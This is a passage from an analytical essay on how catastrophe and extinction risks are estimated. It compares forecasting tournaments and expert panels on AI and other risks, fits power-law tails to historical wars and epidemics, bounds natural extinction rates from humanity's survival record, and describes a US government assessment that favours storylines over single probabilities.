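But different people forecast different links at different times, and nobody has to make the forecasts consistent. The community also gave a 13% chance that a 10% loss from any cause would become a 95% loss. Multiplying this by the 32% chance of a 10% loss gives a 4.2% chance of losing 95% of humanity, which is less than the 7.2% for AI alone. Both figures can't be right, because the risk from any cause includes the risk from AI. A single forecaster who saw both products would have to change at least one answer.

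### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful answers, giving 169 forecasters months to think and a reason to listen to one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. The other 89 were experts on nuclear weapons, biological risks, AI or catastrophic risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

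The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accuracy, but they could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. For dates after 2030, they also asked each forecaster to predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and rewarded those whose predictions came closest.

The medians for all causes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were:

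| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave roughly twice the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe and six times their probability of extinction. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone than about whether one would happen. Forecasts for only one of the two thresholds would not have shown this.

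Probabilities at two death tolls also limit the probability at any death toll between them. Losing at least half of humanity can't be more likely than losing at least a tenth, or less likely than extinction, so its probability lies between 1% and 9% for a superforecaster who held both medians. That range is wide, and the tournament gives no reason to prefer one part of it.

For AI, the organisers asked about three dates. They counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so that a few scattered survivors wouldn't change the outcome.

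| Median probability from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but their probability of one by 2100 is less than six times as high. Some of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Karger described a clearer example to Rodriguez and Harris, from a later project in which his team brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the team asked about the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

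Karger concludes that the sceptics mostly expect the danger to come later. This is plausible, but his team's thousand-year question also covered cases in which AI halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. Some of the increase in the sceptics' probabilities may therefore come from the broader outcome rather than the later date. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to ask about the same outcomes at both dates.

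Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so different views of how fragile the world is may explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The choice of experts may explain another part. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in these risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

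### The 2026 panel's forecasts for AI

A one-off tournament can't show how opinion changes. In 2025 the same group, the Forecasting Research Institute, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

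The ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe. The organisers kept the definition of more than 10% of people dying within five years, but asked for probabilities under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

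| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

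All six figures are conditional on a scenario, so none of them is the panel's overall estimate of the risk from AI. A person's overall estimate also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who accepts the medians in the table and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Someone with the opposite weights would get 8.4%.

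The organisers also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. AI and non-AI catastrophes could both happen by then, so subtracting one figure from the other gives only the minimum chance of a non-AI catastrophe. For one person with these two answers, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and it would be about 5.6% if the two kinds were independent.

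The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's probability for AI by their probability for all causes. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. That overlap makes AI's share of the risk harder to determine, since a pandemic that terrorists designed with an AI system's help might count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both.

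The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth round, held in June and July 2026. The questions were about benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth, and the round added no forecasts of catastrophe.

In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, AI experts gave 10%, even on the assumption of rapid progress. The fall may have nothing to do with changing opinion, because the organisers recruited different people and attached different conditions. The comparison with inflation surveys will hold only when the same panel answers the same question several times.

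### Annual rates between the dates

Three dates are enough to show roughly when a panel expects the danger. If the cumulative probability is P₁ at one date and P₂ at another n years later, the average hazard rate between them is

h = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/n).

The fraction is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe until the second date, given that none has happened by the first. Under rapid progress, the chance of having avoided one is 99% in 2030 and 95% in 2050. Dividing gives 0.9596, and the twentieth root of that is 0.9979, so the hazard rate is about 0.21% a year. The same calculation for the other periods, starting in mid-2026 and treating each date as the end of the year, gives:

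| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.046% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.020% a year | 0.11% a year |

Under rapid progress, the rate halves after 2050. If it stayed at 0.21%, the probability by 2100 would be about 14% instead of 10%. An expert might expect the danger to fall because governments and companies will learn to control the technology.

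The rate can also fall without any such improvement. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI carries a constant hazard of 2.8% a year, and a 90% chance that it carries none. They would forecast a 1.2% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 5.0% by 2050 and 8.8% by 2100, close to the panel's medians. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the safe case, so the forecaster's average hazard rate falls even though the hazard in the dangerous case stays constant. The three medians are consistent with both this view and a belief that society will adapt, although the two might justify different policies.

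The calculation also depends heavily on round numbers. If the median for 2100 had been 12% instead of 10%, the rate after 2050 would have been 0.15% a year, about 40% higher.

There is a more basic objection to these rates, which is that no expert need hold the views they describe. The organisers find the median separately for each date, and the person in the middle for 2050 may not be in the middle for 2100. This invented panel of three has the same medians as the real one under rapid progress:

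| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual rate, 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10% | 0.20% |
| B | 5% | 5.5% | 0.01% |
| C | 8% | 20% | 0.28% |
| Median of each column | 5% | 10% | 0.20% |

The median for 2050 is B's answer and the median for 2100 is A's. A reader who sees only those two medians will calculate a rate of 0.11% a year after 2050, but nobody on the panel believes the rate is near that. The median of the forecasters' own rates is almost twice as high. This difference would hardly matter in a panel whose members largely agreed, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts.

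Medians preserve one of the consistency rules. If every member's probability rises with time, the median rises too, so the series 1%, 5%, 10% is a possible set of beliefs. But medians don't preserve sums, differences or ratios, so the same problem arises when a reader subtracts the median for extinction from the median for a 10% loss, or multiplies the medians in a chain like that of Metaculus. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the quantity for each forecaster and then taking the median, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with AI's share of the total risk. Nobody can do this from the published medians, so organisers who want others to derive hazard rates have to release the individual answers.

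### A threshold that combines deaths with other harms

The exercises so far define catastrophe by deaths or population loss alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, uses a broader definition. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from AI, including fraud, loss of privacy, environmental harm and weapons. Experts rated the severity only of the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

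For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm. Two of them are enough to show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
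| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

An outcome could also reach the top level through a worldwide collapse of democracy, a lasting authoritarian regime, global ecological collapse or a total loss of privacy.

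The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no further measures against them. The mean estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as deception or skill at designing weapons), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With "pragmatic" measures, the mean estimates for the first two fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

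These numbers look wildly inconsistent with the forecasting panels' answers for the same year:

| Group and assumption | What counts | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.35% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 1% |
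| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities, no new measures | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or another harm at the top level | 21.5% |

Different thresholds could explain much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues point out that a million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold. An outcome could also reach the Delphi's top level without any deaths. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the others are medians. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting and may have been unusually worried, since some had volunteered.

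It is impossible to tell how much each of these contributes, because the threshold combines different harms with "or". The probability of any one harm can't exceed the probability that at least one of them happens, so the experts' average probability that dangerous capabilities will kill more than a million people could be anywhere from 0% to 21.5%. Suppose one expert gives a 19% chance of a financial loss of over $100 billion with few deaths and a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, while another reverses the two figures. Both put 20 points in the top level, even though they disagree almost completely about how dangerous AI is.

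The financial route is probably the easiest. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Slow losses might also qualify if an expert adds them up over the five years. Even with slow AI progress, the 2026 panel's median expert expected the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI to grow from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031. Those losses would total more than $150 billion over five years. AI would be responsible for only part of this, but a fraud expert could reasonably put many points in the top level while expecting no mass deaths.

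Defining a catastrophe by either deaths or financial losses also sets an exchange rate between them, even if unintentionally. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths gives $1 million per death in the definition that Baum reports (10 million deaths or $10 trillion) and $100,000 per death in the Delphi study. The forecasting panel has the same problem. In the same round of 2026, its organisers asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which works out at $2 billion per death. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, but most disasters that kill 50 people cost far less than $100 billion, so the answer is mainly about deaths. In the Delphi study, the financial threshold is so low that the answers are probably mainly about financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest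 that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The top level has no upper limit, so it covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. Two risks with the same 12% probability could therefore have very different exceedance curves above a million deaths. There is also a gap just below the top level, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers had raised the minimum for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion after noticing that some risks already exceeded that amount every year.

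The 18 risks also do not combine into one probability, because they are related and their categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could belong under weapons or dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability.

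Readers of a summary can easily miss the definition. The University of Queensland (2026) listed the alternatives of deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy and civil rights when it announced the results. But on the study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the definition comes well after the first finding, that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". A reader who stops at that finding might well picture something like the tournament's 800 million deaths.

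The researchers combined the harms because they wanted to rank very different risks on one scale, and a threshold of deaths alone would give almost no weight to a worldwide tyranny or the end of privacy. If they had asked about each of the ten kinds of harm separately, an expert who rated all 24 risks at five levels in two scenarios would have had to supply 2,400 numbers instead of 240. It would take less work to keep the combined scale and add two questions for each risk: how many of the points in the top level are for outcomes that kill more than a million people, and how many are for those that kill more than a tenth of humanity? The answers would provide two values on the surface P(x, T), and the second could be compared with the forecasting panels' figures.

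## The case for fitting the curve to past disasters

Forecasting panels rely on judgment, and careful people who have heard the same arguments can still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of six. Many statisticians prefer to start with past disasters. Few have killed a tenth of humanity, but hundreds have killed smaller shares. If the sizes of disasters follow a regular pattern, an analyst can estimate it from the common ones and extend it to the rare ones. Unlike simulating a pandemic, this doesn't require a model of contagion.

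The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found such a pattern for wars in the early twentieth century. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, the frequency of wars in his data fell as an inverse power of the number of deaths, so one formula covered both minor and catastrophic wars.

### From death tolls to a tail index

The analyst first divides each death toll by the world population of the time. These examples use the middle estimates from Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*:

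| Conflict | Deaths | World population | Share lost | Same share of 7.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars in China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 18.8% | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3.2% | 228 million |

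The ancient figures are very uncertain. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think even 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians long inferred the deaths from a fall in China's tax census, but the count may have fallen because the rebellion left fewer officials to take it. The Three Kingdoms wars lasted sixty years. If their deaths were spread evenly, less than 2% of humanity died in any five years, so a forecasting panel would not count the wars as a 10% catastrophe.

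The analyst then chooses a minimum size, u, and fits a Pareto distribution to the losses above it. Under this distribution, the chance that a loss of at least u is also at least x is

(u/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. The minimum is necessary because small disasters often follow a different pattern and are more likely to be missing from the records. The next table takes a disaster that kills at least 0.1% of humanity, about 8 million people today, and gives the chance that it reaches three larger sizes.

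| Tail index | At least 1% | At least 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Multiplying these chances by the annual frequency of losses above 0.1% gives the exceedance curve. The lowest and highest indices give frequencies that differ by a factor of 100 at a 10% loss and by a factor of 1,000 at extinction. The analyst has to estimate the index from disasters that were nearly all much smaller than these.

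### Two thousand years of wars

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which can bend near the minimum but behaves like the ordinary Pareto for large losses. A theorem supports this choice by showing that, for a wide class of distributions, the part above a high enough minimum comes close to this shape. It doesn't specify how high the minimum must be, so Cirillo and Taleb inspected plots of the data and chose 145,000 deaths after scaling.

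Their estimate corresponds to a tail index of 0.63, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.74. A war that kills at least 0.1% of humanity would then have about a 5.5% chance of killing at least 10%, or between 3% and 8% across the interval. This range covers only sampling error in the fit.

An index below 1 creates a problem. The average of such a distribution is infinite, and the formula gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale of losses before fitting the curve. If y is the share lost, and the minimum is small enough to ignore, their transformation is

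z = −ln(1 − y).

A loss of 1% becomes 1.005% and a loss of 10% becomes 10.5%, so most of the data hardly change. But 50% becomes 69%, 99% becomes 461%, and the loss of everyone becomes infinite. The method fits the distribution to the transformed losses, z, which have no upper limit, and then converts the results back to shares of humanity.

The converted curve has a finite average, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean. For conflicts above the minimum, it is 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the scaled record, because the curve allows for wars larger than any that have happened. By their account, an analyst who used the recorded average in a cost-benefit calculation would underestimate the losses by about half.

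The transformation makes little difference to the chance of a 10% loss, but it largely determines the chance of losing nearly everyone. With an index of 0.63, the ordinary Pareto formula gives a war that has killed 0.1% of humanity a 1.3% chance of going on to kill everyone. With the transformation, the chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors is about 0.25%, and the chance of leaving none is exactly zero. The data can't be used to tell which treatment is better, because no conflict on the list killed more than 19% of humanity, and the transformation only changes 19% to 21%.

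Cirillo and Taleb also use their list to question whether war has declined since 1945. In the unscaled data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, a sixty-year period has about a 52% chance of containing none, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline.

Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps in the record by randomly removing up to 10% of the conflicts above the minimum in each of 100,000 trials. The index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials. But historians are more likely to have missed small wars than large ones, as Cirillo and Taleb assume, and random removal doesn't test for that. Suppose the true index is 1, and 100 wars killed at least 0.1% of humanity, ten of which killed at least 1%. If historians missed half of the 90 smaller wars, the index would appear to be 0.74, and the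 chance that a war that kills at least 0.1% goes on to kill at least 10% would appear to be 3.3% instead of 1%.

### Four centuries of epidemics

The distribution for epidemics has a similar tail. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including 182 with a known duration and death toll. They excluded later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how they ended.

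Marani and colleagues measured intensity, which is the share of humanity that an epidemic kills per year. Intensity has no fixed maximum, since a disease could in principle kill everyone in a month. They say this avoids arbitrary assumptions about losses close to the whole population, a problem Cirillo and Taleb discussed in a 2020 paper on contagious diseases.

The 1918 influenza had the highest intensity of any epidemic on Marani and colleagues' list. Estimates of its death toll range from 20 million to 100 million, or roughly 1% to 5% of humanity. The researchers used 32 million deaths over three years, a total loss of about 1.7% and an intensity of 0.57% a year.

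Marani and colleagues fitted a tail index of 0.71 for epidemics, close to the 0.63 for wars. They assumed that the distribution of sizes stays constant, but let the number of epidemics per year vary because it had changed ninefold since 1600. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza has a return period of 879 years, with a 95% interval of 730 to 1,081. At the rate around 1918, the return period was 181 years. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, which they think possible within decades, the return period would fall from 879 years to 292.

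The interval comes from changing each recorded intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction and refitting the curve 10,000 times, so it covers errors in the historical records but not errors in the method. The original 2021 version gave a return period of 400 years, with an interval of 332 to 489. A correction in March 2023 more than doubled the estimate, putting it far outside the original interval.

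Extending the corrected curve to an intensity of 10% a year gives a return period of about 6,800 years, or a 1.5% chance per century. This differs from the chance of losing 10% of humanity, because an epidemic with an intensity of 2% a year would also kill that many if it lasted five years. The extension also goes well beyond the data, since 10% a year is nearly 18 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza. In a 2021 conference abstract that predates the correction, Marani and colleagues went further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity has a return period of less than 12,000 years.

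### Base rates for all causes

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, took a simpler approach and combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that size, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity lost (a tail index of 1), so losses of at least 10% should occur at a rate of about 0.2% a year.

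At a rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity between mid-2022 and the end of 2100 is 14.5%. That falls between the forecasts of the median superforecaster (9%) and the median expert (20%) in the 2022 tournament. Steinhardt expected AI to add to the historical rate. But the 0.2% is an extrapolation, because by Sandman's count only two events in history have reached 10%, both before 1500. Two events in two thousand years suggest a rate nearer 0.1% a year, which would give a 7.5% chance by 2100.

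The recorded rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects this is because historians missed many earlier events. Famines and major wars have been far rarer since about 1960, and he thinks the improvement in food supply is more likely to last than the peace.

Steinhardt's figures also show why the minimum matters. Losses of at least 0.1% occur at a rate of 8% a year, four times the rate for losses of at least 1%. That ratio corresponds to a tail index of about 0.6 between those sizes. Extending that index upwards, instead of switching to 1, would give a rate of 0.5% a year for losses of at least 10%, two and a half times his estimate.

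### Can a fitted tail rule out extinction by war?

The same choice can change an estimate of extinction risk by a factor of millions. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) studied the share of humanity that conflicts killed each year from 1400 to 2000. Grilo first fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years, then fitted Pareto distributions to increasingly narrow parts of the tail.

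| Fit | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Median of all types of distribution | 0 |
| 95th percentile of all types | 1 in 20 |
| Generalised Pareto, worst 10% of years | 1 in 2,900 |
| Pareto, worst 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Pareto, worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |

Grilo rightly rejects the 1 in 20, which would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving the six centuries in the data. The 1 in 8,000 is close to the researcher Stephen Clare's estimate of a 0.95% chance of extinction by war between 2023 and 2099. Grilo prefers the last figure because the frequency of bad years falls much faster once deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity. Grilo argues that the worst years are the best guide to extinction and that 32 of them are enough for a reliable estimate.

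Grilo says this steepening is to be expected because deaths can't exceed the world population. But that limit can't have had much effect, because even the worst year killed only 1% of humanity, and Cirillo and Taleb's transformation changes 1% to just 1.005%. Counting by year probably matters more. A war that kills 5% of humanity over ten years appears as ten losses of 0.5%, so the yearly data don't show its full size.

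The 32 worst years are also weaker evidence than 32 separate wars would be. The worst of them fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War was the main contributor. If that war accounts for most of the 32 years, the fit largely describes how its deaths varied from year to year.

The prominence of 1630 depends on a correction for incomplete records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that they include only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400 but nearly all of them in the twentieth century. He called his guesses "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo used them to scale up each year's total, which multiplies the deaths in 1630 by nearly 12. Without this correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars. The records are most incomplete outside Europe, so the correction probably inflates the death toll of a well-documented European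 war to make up for missing wars elsewhere, some of which may have happened in quieter years.

A second reply to Grilo is that the largest wars may not follow the pattern of the others. Statisticians call such outliers "dragon kings". Grilo answers that the unseen part of the tail could just as well be steeper than the fitted curve as flatter. That is true, but a steeper tail would only move an annual probability of 1 in 110 billion closer to zero, while a flatter one could raise it a millionfold. Someone who gives 1% weight to the generalised Pareto in the table, and treats the risk as zero otherwise, gets 1 in 290,000 a year, nearly 400,000 times Grilo's preferred figure. Grilo considers the generalised Pareto a poor fit, but six centuries of survival don't rule it out as they do the 1 in 20.

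Technology is the most serious difficulty, because nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of the 601 years. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed people in Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the period without producing a heavier tail, and that only extraordinary evidence could justify a much higher estimate. Steinhardt argues that new technology alone is a weak reason to go far above the base rate, since most inventions have caused no catastrophe. He looks instead for technologies that resemble past causes of mass death, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

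The steady improvement of guns and explosives is good evidence about the next improvement of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about weapons that could cause a famine on every continent, because no war in the data involved their large-scale use. Grilo's result is therefore a reason to think that wars like those of 1400 to 2000 would not end humanity, but the figure of 1 in 110 billion is far too precise for a war fought with newer weapons.

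### The evidence from human survival

The record for natural causes of extinction is much longer, and estimating their risk doesn't require fitting a tail. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate p is constant, the chance of surviving n years is again (1 − p)^n.

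A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would have given humanity about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance. Longer records give tighter bounds:

| Record | Rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
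| 315,000 years, with older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance of such a long record at a given rate, not the chance that the rate is that high, which would require a prior to calculate. A rate of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 0.11% per century.

The bound covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, which a list of scenarios would miss. It also provides a check on fitted curves. Extending the corrected curve of Marani and colleagues to an intensity of 100% a year gives a return period of about 35,000 years. If every such epidemic killed everyone, and the rate had always been the same, humanity would have had about a 0.3% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Either the tail gets steeper beyond the data, or epidemics on that scale leave survivors or need modern travel to spread.

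Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, because early humans did not face nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If just 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound.

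Some researchers object that nobody could observe a record in which humanity had died out. If developing science takes a species a long time, every species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was. Humanity's record might therefore reflect luck rather than safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species becomes able to study its past. In the simplest, the ability arises by chance in a single step. Even if that step takes billions of years on average, the 10% bound only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if species usually died out within about 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have to do so unusually early, and would typically find a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

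The objection succeeds if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every surviving species would then find a record at least that long, so the record would reveal nothing about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable implausible. Their multi-step model can reconcile the human record with a rate of 1 in 14,000 only if science requires 16 steps, and science would then have less than a 0.02% chance of arising within 100,000 years. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence about science is indirect, but it suggests that chance had a large effect on the timing. Other species provide a check that depends less on human observers. Even the highest estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years,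 is well below the bound for *Homo sapiens*.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts for the sake of argument that natural extinction is unlikely, but argues that natural catastrophes still matter. The bound applies only to the x = 100% edge of the surface P(x, T). Eruptions could have killed half of humanity several times without ending the record. Baum adds that modern societies depend on global trade and infrastructure, so a hazard that scattered groups of hunters survived might still cause civilisation to collapse. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. By the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a record of that length without a worldwide collapse would lower the 10% bound only to about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, and the global civilisation that concerns Baum is much younger.

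## The case against attaching probabilities to some catastrophes

The approaches described so far all produce a number, but the evidence behind it ranges from 200,000 years of human survival to an informal survey at a conference. Some analysts think a precise probability is misleading when the evidence is very thin, because 3% looks the same whether it comes from a thousand observations or a guess. They would rather describe the danger and the state of the evidence, or give something less precise than a single probability.

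### The US government's assessment

In the U.S. Code, Congress required the first US assessment of these risks to include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic risk over the next thirty years, and estimates for the most worrying individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards and explains its approach in a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Its summary gives no total risk estimate for the six.

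Willis and colleagues were mainly worried about the lack of evidence. AI is new, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could cause extreme climate change. The last known supereruption, a volcanic eruption at least 100 times the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, happened about 26,000 years ago. This lack of evidence is unavoidable because global catastrophes are by definition worse than anything in recent history, as Baum (2019) notes in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*. Analysts often fill such gaps by asking experts for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues thought that even a structured survey would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks.

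Willis and colleagues also objected to comparing the six hazards mainly by probability, which they thought "would submerge more information than it would reveal". People often compare risks by multiplying probability by consequence, but these hazards arise from very different processes, and the evidence for them differs just as much.

For each hazard, they instead asked how it causes harm, how bad the harm could be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. Researchers call this a storyline approach. In the storyline for a supereruption, sulphur reaches the stratosphere and dims the sunlight, harvests fail and people starve. Scientists know roughly how often such eruptions happen, but their estimates of the sulphur released vary tenfold, and most published death tolls are speculative. A single probability of losing a tenth of humanity would not show which step is least understood.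 The storyline also shows officials where they could intervene. They can't stop the eruption, but they could store food.

### Likelihoods in different formats

Willis and colleagues did give numbers where they thought the evidence could support them. Their summary sets each likelihood beside a description of the evidence:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 30 m wide: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
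| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but incomplete records and limited knowledge of global effects |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust near-term temperature forecasts, but much uncertainty about tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
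| Pandemic | No number | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little evidence on accidents or engineered diseases |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling |

Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities. Willis and colleagues warn readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability. Analysts can have low confidence that a catastrophe would end civilisation without having high confidence that civilisation would survive.

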